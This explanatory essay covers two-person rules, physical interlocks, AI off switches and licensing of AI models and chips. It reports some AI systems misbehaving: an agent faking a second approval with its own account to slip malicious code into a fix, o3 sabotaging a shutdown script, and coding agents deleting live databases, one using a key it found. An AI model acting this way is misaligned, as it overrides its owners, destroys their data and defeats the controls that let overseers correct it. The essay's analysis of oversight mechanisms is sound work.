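AI companies use two-person rules to protect a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards or monitoring. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying advanced models. No employee would have permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needed temporary access would have to give a coworker a reason.

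The research organization RAND (2024) made more detailed recommendations in *Securing AI Model Weights* for the third of its five security levels, which should stop criminal groups and malicious insiders. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to bypass this approval. Several people, including a key executive, must approve each copy of the full weights, and only 20 people may have the ability to make copies. Even authorized users should work through software that makes the weights hard to copy. This matters because a colleague who approves access for debugging can't see what the engineer does afterward.

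Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people with access to model weights to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. A smaller group gives a thief fewer possible accomplices, but researchers would have to wait more often.

Anthropic adopted a version of the two-person rule with its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. An employee who wants access to the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights, which is plausible, since a hacker who steals one employee's credentials still needs another person to agree.

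The standard is not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The second party reviews requests from these same people. The rule may still stop some of them, but an engineer with a believable reason could get an honest colleague's approval and then misuse the access.

Anthropic still uses the rule, but outsiders can't judge how strictly. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model lists both the second employee's approval and the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. The company's August 2026 risk report again includes two-party approval among ten security controls, according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. It has good reasons to hide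 weaknesses from thieves, but it could publish how often approvers refuse requests and how often they catch a planted bad one without revealing much.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, companies should have controls that prevent even the insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, from using AI to cause a catastrophe. This is close to what would be needed to stop a company's leaders from using its models to seize power. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. A second signature would do little to restrain a chief executive who can fire anyone who refuses to sign, so at least one approver would need to answer to someone else.

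AI agents create another problem, because one agent can pretend to be two people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested several models with internet access and with some of their safeguards removed. According to rud.is, one agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a public software project, then used a second account it controlled to fake an approval. This would satisfy a two-party rule that only counts accounts. Physical security keys make the trick harder if a person has to touch each one, so both the employee requesting access and the approver should need a key. Anthropic's 2025 standard includes hardware keys among its general access controls, but its description of two-party control doesn't specify whether the approver must use one.

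## The operating record of physical interlocks

An interlock works by withholding the power, key or connection that an action needs. A security key that a person has to touch is a small interlock. A hacker who steals an employee's password still can't log in, because the login also requires the employee's physical key. By contrast, if a company only tells an AI agent never to delete files, the agent can still delete them, and the files are safe only as long as it obeys.

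A good interlock can stop a machine's errors even when nobody is paying attention. Its main weakness is that people switch it off.

### Robots, warheads and chemical plants

A technician who programs an industrial robot from inside its safety fence holds a control with an enabling switch. The robot can move only while the technician keeps the switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard, as a frightened person might, stops the robot. The robot also stops if the technician faints, so the switch fails closed. But someone can hold the switch in position for an hour without watching the robot.

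A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that interrupts the arming process, so the weapon can't detonate as designed until someone enters the right code. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes these locks as supplements to "administrative controls", meaning the rules on who may use a weapon. Some early models had a single four-digit code. At ten seconds per attempt, a thief could try all 10,000 combinations in about 28 hours, so later models used longer codes and shut down after several wrong attempts.

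President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Military leaders worried that the locks would slow a retaliatory strike. According to O'Donnell, a military writer, former launch officer Bruce Blair claimed in 2004 that commanders had once set the launch codes for all Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. If Blair was right, the locks wouldn't have stopped anyone who knew about the zeros.

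Chemical plants use interlocks too. One computer runs the process by adjusting valves and heaters. A separate safety system has its own pressure sensor, a simple controller and a shutoff valve, and it closes the valve at a set pressure whatever the main computer is doing. Engineers keep the two apart because a fault that makes the main computer raise the pressure could also keep it from detecting the rise. The safety system includes a human veto if the valve stays shut until an operator resets it by hand.

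In 2017, hackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A physical key switch should have blocked changes to the controllers' programs, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes. The plant survived because the hackers accidentally triggered a shutdown.

### How often a safety system may fail

The international standard IEC 61511 rates industrial safety systems by how often they fail when needed. These bands apply to systems that are needed no more than about once a year:

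| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Emergencies per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose a plant's main computer lets the pressure rise dangerously once every five years, and the company will accept a burst tank at most once in 1,000 years. The safety system must then fail in no more than 1 of every 200 emergencies, or 0.5%, which falls within level 2.

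Suppose also that the safety system develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and that engineers test it every year and repair what they find. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the system is out of action 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of the time, which just meets the target. If engineers test it only every four years, a fault stays hidden for two years on average, so the system is out of action 2% of the time and a tank bursts once every 250 years.

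Switching the system off is worse. If a manager disables it for two weeks a year because it keeps interrupting production, the system fails in about 4.3% of emergencies even with annual testing, and a tank bursts about once every 116 years.

The radiologists who missed 30% of planted cancers and the testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands fall far short of the weakest band, and the AI classifier that missed 11% of those commands falls just short of it. The comparison is rough, because recognizing high pressure is much easier than recognizing a bad command. Calculations like the one above also include only the faults that engineers have thought of, which was a serious problem with the Therac-25.

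### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer patients with radiation. It could treat them with a weak electron beam or fire a much stronger one at a metal target to produce X-rays. Without the target in place, the strong beam could kill the patient.

The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented overdoses whatever the software did. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the manufacturer, AECL, chose not to duplicate all of them in the newer Therac-25 and relied more on software. AECL's safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but left out programming errors. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

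In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software missed part of the correction. In the first accident, the machine paused, displayed "Malfunction 54" and incorrectly showed an underdose because the beam had overwhelmed its sensors. Operators often saw such pauses and could resume treatment by pressing one key. The operator pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose.

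That pause was an approval gate. It showed the operator a cryptic message and a false reading, and after many harmless pauses the operator had little reason to suspect that this one was different.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that killed people on the Therac-25, but its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. A physicist noticed that students kept blowing fuses on a Therac-20 and traced the problem to the way they edited the treatment settings. Few accident records offer such a clean comparison, although the two machines also differed in other ways.

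The interlock also hid the error. Because the Therac-20 had injured nobody, users learned of the error only after the deaths in Tyler. An organization that relies on interlocks should find out why each one was triggered, even when it prevented harm.

AECL first responded by telling hospitals to remove the up-arrow key, which operators used for editing, and tape over its contacts. In January 1987 a different software error caused another overdose, in Yakima, Washington. According to Leveson and Turner, the US Food and Drug Administration then demanded a hardware interlock to check the position of the turntable that held the target. AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner advise keeping standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Decades later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the remaining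 hardware backups, which can make them useless against a software fault.

### Workers who disable safety devices

AECL left interlocks out of its design, but factory workers often disable the ones they have. The best-known evidence is *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), which reports two surveys of German metalworking firms. In one, 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, estimated what share of protective devices workers had tampered with. The average answer was 37%, which Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, divide into 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. This is an informed guess rather than a count. Specialists employed by the companies gave a lower figure, just under a third.

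For the other survey, inspectors examined 202 actual cases of tampering. The full German report, from the accident insurers' association DGUV, found that disabling a device took 12 minutes on average. Operators most often said that tampering sped up their work, and many wanted a better view of what the machine was doing. In about 9% of cases, the job couldn't be done otherwise. Companies tolerated the tampering in almost 60% of cases.

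Operators also thought disabling a guard was fairly safe. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. Experience probably misled the operators, because a machine with a disabled guard usually doesn't hurt anyone on a given day. When workers disabled a device for one task, such as setting up the machine, they left it disabled for automatic running more than two-thirds of the time.

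A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, questioned 839 people, again mostly safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers had disabled safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and on 39.6% in wood and metal companies. We can't tell from these figures whether tampering has become more or less common, because the older survey asked about devices, and one machine can have several.

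Where managers tolerated tampering, 36.8% of respondents knew of a resulting accident, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Tolerating tampering may well cause accidents, but some respondents supervised several companies and so had more chances to encounter both tolerance and accidents. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from tampering.

Respondents said workers disable safeguards most often when troubleshooting. Punishing them is unlikely to stop this if the interlock makes part of their job impossible. A better remedy is a mode that lets them watch the machine move slowly with the guard open. Similarly, AI developers could give an agent a disposable copy of the database for debugging. Otherwise, a frustrated engineer may give the agent full access to the real database and forget to revoke it.

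### Knight Capital and the limits on trading

On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital started using new trading software. A technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers, which still held an old program that kept sending orders after it had filled a customer's order. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

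Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. A system had sent them 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but they didn't usually read such messages. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits or block orders. The engineers had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. One attempt, which removed the new software from the seven good servers, made the problem worse.

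The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The controls must be designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside reasonable prices or sizes, or look like duplicates. The broker must keep control of the financial limits, and its chief executive must certify the system every year. These limits are software, but they work like an interlock if the trading program can't get an order to the exchange without passing them, and they contain a human veto if only a person can raise them.

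Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so they would have reached $2 million in roughly a second. The account also held other positions, so a workable limit might have been higher, but even an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the trading in under a minute, faster than any human supervisor could have.

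On May 2, 2022, a trader in Citigroup's London office who was trying to sell $58 million of shares typed the number into the wrong field and created a $444 billion order. *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a pop-up with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Two hard limits that the trader couldn't override blocked $248 billion. A final prompt then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

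Further automatic controls held back most of the rest. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after the first warning. The bank lost $48 million. Its New York desk had used a hard limit on the total size of such orders since 2013, but the London desk had none.

Firms can weaken hard limits without removing them. *Market Access Rule*, a list of findings from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, cites firms that set unreasonable limits, exempted certain types of order, or had no proper approval process for changing limits during the day.

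### Keys, motors and off switches for AI

In July 2025 an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which replaced an instruction with something closer to an interlock.

The simplest interlock for an agent is a missing credential, meaning a password or digital key. The agent can have a key for reading and editing while a person keeps the one for deleting, paying or publishing. GitHub's coding agent, launched in May 2025, could save its changes only to separate branches, so a person had to merge them into the main code. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published that September, shoppers who are present sign the exact basket and price, typically with a key stored on their device.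 Shoppers can also sign an instruction in advance, such as to buy tickets below a certain price. Nobody then approves the actual purchase, so the instruction works more like a trading limit.

Separate keys don't help if the agent can find the ones it wasn't given. In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had run into a login problem, found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. The company had created the key to manage web addresses, but the hosting service let it do far more. Hosting services could prevent much of this by offering keys with narrower permissions and delaying permanent deletion.

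For a machine that moves, the interlock can sit between the AI and the motor. A language model could send commands to a robot at any time, but the motors would get power only while a worker held an enabling switch. The circuit that cuts the power should be simple and inaccessible to the model. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners advised that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial control systems. They also recommended sending data out to the AI rather than giving the AI a permanent connection into the plant.

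Cutting a robot's power isn't always safe. A humanoid robot falls over without it, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. Engineers working on an international standard for robots that balance have had to deal with this, since older rules mostly treat an unpowered robot as harmless.

A power or network cut-off for an AI system also has to be somewhere the system can't change it. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems and warned it that a script would shut down its computer. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. It could do this because the script was a file it could edit, unlike a circuit breaker in another room.

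### Why an off switch may go unused

An interlock secures only the actions that have to pass through it. A coded lock on a warhead doesn't stop a thief from taking out the plutonium. An agent without the key to a company's bank account can still email a clerk and ask for an urgent transfer, and an AI that can only read a plant's pressure gauges can still give the operator bad advice. Cutting the power to a data center doesn't stop a copy of the model running elsewhere, although chips that need a licence to run might stop it. Interlocks therefore work much better for actions that have to go through a single point, such as opening a valve, than for persuasion.

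A cut-off also needs someone willing to use it. Suppose an AI system schedules a hospital group's operations and orders its drugs, and the manager thinks there is a 2% chance that it is about to cause $1 billion of harm. The expected loss is $20 million. If shutting the system down costs $5 million, the manager should do it, but if the hospitals have become so dependent on it that a shutdown costs $50 million, leaving it running looks better, even though the danger is the same. The manager may also be blamed for the disruption and get no credit for preventing a disaster that nobody saw.

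A shutdown can do a lot of harm. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centers in Virginia disrupted banks, payment apps and government websites for hours. Few officials would deliberately cause that on a suspicion. Under the June 2026 White House memorandum against supplier shutdowns, a company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a military AI system can't switch the system off by itself.

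Organizations can make a cut-off easier to use. A hospital could work without the system for a few hours every month, which would keep staff in practice and reveal which tasks they can no longer do by hand. It could also install separate cut-offs, so that a pharmacist can stop the drug orders without canceling every operation. And it should decide in advance what justifies shutting the system off and who may do it, which Knight's engineers had to work out while the company was losing about $10 million a minute.

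## Licences to deploy AI and chips that need permission to run

A licence lets someone outside an organization stop an AI system before a hospital or bank depends on it. In law, a licence is a public authority's approval of a product, and the authority can refuse it or later withdraw it. Engineers have proposed another kind of licence for AI chips, a file signed by a regulator. A chip would run only while it had a valid file.

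Legal licences are old and common, though hardly any country requires one for general-purpose AI models. A company can break the law and release its model without a licence, but it can't run a model on chips that have shut down. However, no company appears to sell an AI chip that needs a regulator's permission to run, and a regulator who could shut down chips would have great power over everyone who uses them.

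### What a regulator can test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. The manufacturer can usually show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which is quicker than proving from scratch that it is safe but can carry over the older device's weaknesses. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes, which lets the manufacturer retrain its software within agreed limits without applying again.

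Each of these licences covers a particular use, which makes testing easier. A regulator can test stroke-detection software on a few thousand scans from patients with known diagnoses. But a general-purpose model can write code, give legal advice and help plan an experiment, and no set of test cases covers everything its users will try.

Aviation regulators' usual target for a fault that would destroy an airliner is less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Proving this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, because N failure-free hours only show that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Engineers instead calculate the risk from how often each part fails and how the failures can combine. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model. A regulator could sensibly refuse a model that failed a safety test, but a pass would be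 much weaker evidence of safety than an aircraft's certificate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even an aircraft's certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, the company pays these employees and decides whether to promote them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, according to a 2020 House transportation committee investigation.

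The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a design from the 1960s. The new version had software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made it about four times as powerful and let it act at lower speeds, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not find out. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

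The FAA had the legal power to say no, but the people who used that power relied on the applicant to tell them what they were approving. A user who approves an AI agent's command after reading only the agent's description of it has the same problem.

The FAA was also slow to withdraw its approval. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it three days after the second crash, later than China and the EU.

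Delegating checks to companies can work. Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than any official could, and flying became extremely safe under similar arrangements. Delegation causes trouble when a company is in a hurry to sell what it is checking. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of the final certificates for individual planes again, but only in alternate weeks. Government inspectors issue the rest, so the FAA can compare Boeing's checks with its own. An AI regulator could do the same.

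### Where AI models need approval

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on advanced AI models, and none requires approval before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors could report that a company had ignored its safety framework but could not keep the model off the market.

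The EU's AI Act doesn't require approval for general-purpose models, although the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw one. In March 2024 the Indian government told companies to get explicit permission before releasing unreliable or undertested models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later.

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In practice, officials can hold up a release. The official testing standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permissible ones. Testing both is better than the practice in many Western safety reports, which mention only how often a model refuses forbidden questions. But many of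 China's forbidden questions are political, so the system is largely a tool of censorship. It also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Washington's eighteen-day licence

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

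Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for two of them, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department used export law to order Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign staff. Mills reports that the department acted because of a method for bypassing the models' safeguards, which could have helped people find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone.

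On June 26 the department let about 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, and reports that allied countries had lost cyber capabilities when the models became unavailable. The department withdrew the whole requirement on June 30. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands.

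So the US government can stop a leading model almost immediately, and it did so without a licensing law. The legal basis was doubtful, though. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether making a model available counts as an export under the department's own rules. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision had no interagency review and did not require one.

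Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it came after release and followed no agreed test. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its motive was safety. In the department's defense, an emergency power has to be quick, and a serious flaw in a model that can write cyberattacks may well be an emergency. But a fast decision can still follow published criteria, and a court can review it afterward.

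Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports such a power in principle. In an essay from that month, quoted by the law professor Rozenshtein, he argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

The voluntary scheme may now work much like a licence. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalized the scheme's details in August but didn't publish them. They were still secret in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration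 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the scheme as voluntary in name only. That seems plausible, since any company that watched Fable disappear has a strong reason to cooperate. A secret licence has the drawbacks of an official one, and outsiders can't check whether its tests are any good.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. AGORA's copy of the bill prohibits deploying any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer takes part in a Department of Energy testing program, and it sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. Unlike a licensing law, the bill would not make release depend on the test results. The department would only test the model and write a report, so a company could still release a model that tested badly.

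The department might cause delays by requesting more material, which developers would have to supply. Within 360 days, it would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. The Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since.

Mills reports that the American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler in September 2026, would give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release. The agency would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. An inspection like this is a veto only if the inspector can also block the release.

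Several proposals would let officials stop a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in court. They had not published a text by mid-September. A bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Both powers are overrides, so they have no effect if the responsible office is too understaffed to act or doesn't notice the danger.

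The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed design. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Department would license private organizations to verify developers' safety measures, and each of the largest developers would have to hire one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

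These limits address most of the complaints about the June letter. The weak point is that developers would hire their own verifiers, who would have a reason to please them, as Boeing's employees did. The act would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on the verifiers' independence, but it might be better for the government to assign the verifiers and charge developers a fee. The act would also stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, an area that California, New York and Illinois already regulate.

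*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models, and would ban superintelligence outright. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes this as a permit system in which the head of the agency would define what counts as "advanced". Because developers would need permission before training, the system could stop a model that would be dangerous even inside the company. It would also let one political appointee decide who may build the most powerful systems.

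These bills will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027. Wilkins reports that the idea of a permit is gaining support among Democrats, who won the midterm elections in November, though more moderate members may not back it.

### How a chip licence would work

Researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested in early 2024 that AI chips could need a regularly renewed licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned the idea into a step-by-step design:

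1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique ID and stores the regulator's public key in the chip's firmware (its built-in software). A public key can check a signature but can't create one. Only the matching private key can do that, and the regulator keeps it.
2. The chip's owner sends the regulator the ID and asks for a licence. The owner can do this by email, so the chip never has to be online.
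3. If the regulator agrees, it signs a small file containing the chip's ID, a licence number and a usage allowance.
4. The chip checks that the signature and ID are right and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number, so that the owner can't use the same licence twice.
5. The chip counts down the allowance as it works. At zero it stops until it gets another licence.

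Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under a week.

To withdraw permission, the regulator stops signing new licences for the chip. The chip won't run without a valid licence, so nobody has to find it or send it a signal. This matters because a smuggler can keep a chip offline in a warehouse.

A person would not approve each renewal, though. A later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), considers a million chips with a thousand separate locks each, all renewed twice a day. A server would have to sign those two billion daily licences automatically. If the server keeps signing until an official tells it to stop, the official has only an override, even though the chips themselves fail closed. The server could instead stop signing unless an official reauthorizes each owner's chips every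 month, which would create an approval gate.

### What exists and what tampering could undo

Much of the technology is already in use for other purposes. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out that iPhones block unauthorized apps and that Google remotely checks whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centers. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers buy a licence to unlock. Petrie found that, according to Nvidia's documents, its H100 chip runs only firmware that the company has signed and can't go back to older versions. Petrie estimated that a basic licensing system could be ready within a year, but more than two years later no manufacturer appears to have released one. Nvidia has built software that can report a chip's rough location, which helps against smuggling but doesn't stop the chip from running.

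Nvidia's experience shows how a firmware lock can fail. In 2021 the company limited how fast some graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then within weeks accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. A licensing system would be simpler because it wouldn't have to recognize what the chip was doing. But Petrie warns that if one flawed release had a genuine signature, owners could install it and avoid the licence indefinitely by never updating it.

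Owners also have physical access to their chips, and might try to alter the memory that records used licences or the meter that counts cycles. CNAS notes that most commercial security features weren't designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden these features. An intermediate goal is a chip that shows permanent signs of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit.

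Petrie's 2025 design would spread thousands of small locks across each chip, each controlling a calculation or connection the chip needs. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Each lock needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would add about 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

A chip licence can only turn a chip on or off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), from a series of reports for the British research agency ARIA, proposes a more ambitious mechanism called flexHEG. A separate processor beside the AI chip would check the chip's work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The designs in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) include a secure enclosure around the hardware and a version with an interlock.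 *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) presents treaties as the most valuable use, because rival countries could verify claims about each other's chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a narrower option, limiting how many chips an owner can connect, which would make it harder to assemble a supercomputer for training.

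These remain proposals, and they all assume that the factory doesn't tamper with the chips. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique is enough to protect a chip from sabotage during design and manufacturing.

### Outages, surveillance and older chips

If the regulator's servers went down, working chips would stop when their licences ran out. Petrie proposes making licences last for days and having a backup way to deliver them, by satellite or even on a storage device. But longer licences make the off switch slower. With weekly licences renewed at random times, chips would stop an average of three and a half days after the regulator's decision, and the last would run for a full week. Owners who had stockpiled licences could keep their chips running for longer.

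The firmware version might be even slower. Its most secure way of recording used licences takes up a little permanent memory each time, and a chip may have room for only tens or hundreds of entries. If it has room for 100 over five years, each licence has to last about 18 days. Waiting for a licence to expire would then be fast enough to stop a long training run but much too slow to stop an AI system attacking a power grid.

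In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it shuts down, so after a power cut an entire data center might need new licences before it could restart, perhaps while its network was also down. Storing spare licences on site would help, but it would weaken the regulator's control.

Surveillance is easier to limit. Under the basic design, the regulator needs to know only a chip's ID and owner, and CNAS argues that neither secret monitoring nor a back door is necessary. The risk is that governments will ask for more once every owner has to apply to them regularly. Petrie already mentions location and purpose as optional parts of an application. FlexHEG would have to monitor a chip's activity more closely, though it could be designed to reveal only whether the owner had followed the rules.

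Chips already sold are harder to control. Petrie suggests requiring owners to install the new firmware if they want to keep their warranty or buy more chips, which might persuade a large cloud company but not a smuggler. These older chips will matter somewhat less as new ones are made. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, today's chips will make up an eighth of the total in three years. That could still be plenty to run a stolen model, and better software lets people do more with old chips.

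### Who holds the key

Buyers may not want a chip that a foreign government can turn off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and the company said publicly that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any. CNAS argues that licences could replace broad export bans, which also drive customers away, and that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. This argument is weaker than it was in 2024. Buyers can avoid the licence more easily as Chinese chips improve, and the June order against Anthropic gave foreign customers a good reason to worry about depending on Washington.

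The most serious objection is that whoever controls the licences could use them to seize or keep power. A president with the only signing key could keep the government's chips running while shutting down those of newspapers, opposition parties and rival companies. Unlike a ban, a shutdown wouldn't require police or soldiers to enforce it.

In reply, Petrie proposes that several regulators, for instance two-thirds of them, must sign each licence. But because chips stop without a new licence, any three of six regulators could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring several signatures therefore protects better against improper approval than against a malicious shutdown.

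Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, which would limit how many chips any one group could turn off, unless all the groups answered to the same president.

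## Models of how human authorization scales

A server could sign two billion chip licences a day, but a person who spends 30 seconds on each request can review only 960 in an eight-hour shift. If a company's AI agents propose 2,000 actions a day, one person would need 16.7 hours to review them all at that pace. Reviewing only 2% of them would take 20 minutes, but the company would then rely on whatever selects those 40 actions.

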